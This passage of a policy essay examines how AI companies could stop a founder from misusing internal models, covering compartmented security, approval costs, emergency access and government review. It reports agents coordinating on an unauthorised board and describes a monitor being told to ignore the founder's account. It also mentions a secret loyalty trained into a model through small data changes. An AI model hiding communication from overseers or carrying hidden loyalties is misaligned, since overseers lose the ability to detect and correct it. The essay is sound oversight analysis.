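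The log readers would also know fewer secrets worth stealing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how this might work at the strictest of their five security levels. A researcher who needs information from another compartment doesn't know who works there, so she sends her request through administrators who can see who is asking for what, but not the technical content. Two researchers in the other compartment write a summary that leaves out the secret technique, and a security officer checks it. Similarly, a log reader could see that the founder had used an unrestricted model for three nights, but not how the model was trained.

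Metadata alone would not show what he had asked the model, so the reader would sometimes need to see the prompts as well. A company could let her read a sample in a secure room without taking copies.

Companies could share some secrets with fewer people than they assume. RAND recommends that even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. Hundreds of people could then work with a model, and notice if it started favouring the founder, while very few could steal it. The trade-off is hardest to avoid for training techniques, because people have to understand them to work on them.

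Strict security can cut objectors off from outside help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at the second of their five security levels, so they see no conflict between security and reporting misconduct. But at the higher levels a company would also review its staff's social media posts, ask about their relationships and restrict their travel, and it might house some of them on site. An engineer under these rules would find it hard to consult a lawyer about her boss. She would need someone inside the secure area to tell, such as an independent director who is cleared to hear the details and doesn't need the founder's support to stay on the board.

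Some of the security measures would constrain leaders if companies applied them at the top. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for mandatory holidays at their fourth level, because irregularities tend to surface when the person who usually hides them is away. A chief executive who handed his accounts to a deputy for two weeks a year would find it harder to keep a private training run going.

### What approval costs software teams

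Approval slows work mainly by making people wait. A manager may need just ten minutes to read a request, but if he reads requests only on Fridays, an engineer who sends one on Monday waits most of a week. She can work on something else, but she may have to relearn the problem when the answer comes.

The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software professionals. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that teams deliver software more slowly when a senior manager or an outside board has to approve their changes. In the 2019 survey, respondents who needed such approval were 2.6 times more likely to be among the low performers. DORA also found no evidence that formal outside review led to fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a stronger claim from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by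 the researchers behind DORA, that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all".

DORA's explanation is that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them together. If the website breaks after a team releases one change, the team knows what to undo, but after 30 it has to find the faulty one while customers wait.

These findings are correlations in survey data, so they may exaggerate the harm. A company whose software keeps breaking may add approvals in response. DORA describes this habit, though it thinks the extra process makes matters worse. More importantly, the surveys measure accidental failures. An approval board of busy managers may be useless at spotting bugs but could still notice that the founder has asked for a copy of the model weights.

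DORA accepts the rule that no individual should control a process from start to finish. It recommends that a colleague review each change as the work goes along, with automated tests to catch mistakes. This form of multi-party authorisation adds little delay and is reasonable for ordinary engineers. It would constrain a founder less, because the colleague who reviews his change also works for him. DORA still sees a role for a senior board in major decisions, such as whether to accept more risk to release a product sooner.

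### Rare acts and daily work

DORA lists treating all changes equally as a mistake. Suppose the staff and AI agents at a company start 5,000 experiments a day. If a person spent five minutes approving each one, the company would need about 52 full-time reviewers, and every experiment would have to wait for approval. Suppose also that 20 times a month somebody asks to copy the weights to a new location, switch off a safeguard, give a person unmonitored access or start a major training run. Spending an hour on each request would take 20 hours a month, and a half-day wait would rarely matter.

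The strictest approvals should therefore apply to acts that are rare and hard to undo. Most, but not all, of the acts a dangerous leader would need are in this group. For example, he could have a secret loyalty trained into a model through many small changes to its data that each look routine. Requiring approval for every change would be far too slow, but a company can log the changes and have someone examine a sample later without delaying anyone.

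Emergencies are a harder case, because a leader who wants to avoid a rule can usually find an emergency to justify it. A company can let anyone stop a model immediately and require a second approval only to restart it. If the chief executive sometimes has to act alone, the system could alert an independent director at once and cancel his special access after 24 hours unless she renewed it. He could then act without delay, but would have to explain himself the next day if the emergency wasn't real.

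### When agents do the research

AI agents change both objections. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research primer on companies' internal use of their own models, predicts that companies will use their best systems to automate the work of AI researchers, their scarcest and most valuable workers, and may never release some of those systems. It cites a 2024 report that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code. At Anthropic, AI's share has since passed 90%.

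Agents make small teams much more practical. A founder who kept a project to ten people used to lose the labour of everyone he left out, which discouraged excessive secrecy. On the very crude assumption that an AI workday is worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 AI workdays per human workday would let 15 people with agents do the work of 100 without them. By the earlier formula, the chance of a leak would fall from 87% to 26%, and the chance of a human objector from 99% to 54%. The company would have better security and fewer witnesses, even if nobody had planned it.

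Agents might object too, but a thousand copies of one model don't make a thousand independent judgments, because if one copy accepts an order, the others probably will as well. A leader can also reword a request in private until a model agrees, whereas each engineer he asks might report him.

Large numbers of agents are also hard to supervise. METR found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board before and during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced this to early May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. These agents were not acting on a leader's orders, but if they had been, few people would have been close enough to the work to notice.

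Automation weakens the objection that controls slow work down when AI can do the reviewing. A model can check an experiment in seconds, so a company could review all 5,000 a day. The objection becomes stronger where a person has to decide, because agents could have done a week's work during a day's wait. This is another reason to reserve human approval for a few very serious actions.

Faster review doesn't protect against a leader who controls the reviewer. People read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag, so whoever writes a monitor's instructions largely decides what people see. An engineer could add a single line telling the monitor to ignore the founder's account, much as FTX's programmers exempted one customer. Internal auditors could test for this by secretly sending the monitor 20 improper requests in the founder's name and counting how many it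 flags.

Stix and colleagues propose that a company give staff different levels of access to internal systems, depending on what each person needs. One team would monitor how staff used the systems, a separate board would oversee decisions about internal use, and the company would share details of the systems' capabilities with selected staff and government agencies. This scheme would constrain leaders only if someone other than the chief executive decided how much access the chief executive needed.

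### Limits on staff during government review

In 2026 the US government reportedly asked companies to limit employees' use of models under review. Under a voluntary framework that officials finalised in August, developers can submit their most capable closed models for up to 30 days of review before release. Nolan reports that the models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and quotes an Axios report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review.

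This evidence is thin. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) notes that Axios relied on three sources, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not released the text. It is unclear whether the limit covers every copy of the model or only the one officials are testing. If it covers only the officials' copy, staff could keep using another copy.

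If the limit covers every copy, companies that agreed to it accepted a month of restricted use, so it is harder for them to argue that half a day is too long to wait for a second signature. But the government asked for models that were almost ready for release, so a founder could have used one privately for months before the review.

The most important unknown is whether "employees" includes the chief executive. If it does, and officials read the logs, he would be monitored by people he could not fire, though he would have to trust them not to misuse what they learned. If it does not, he could spend the month using a model that most of his staff were barred from using.
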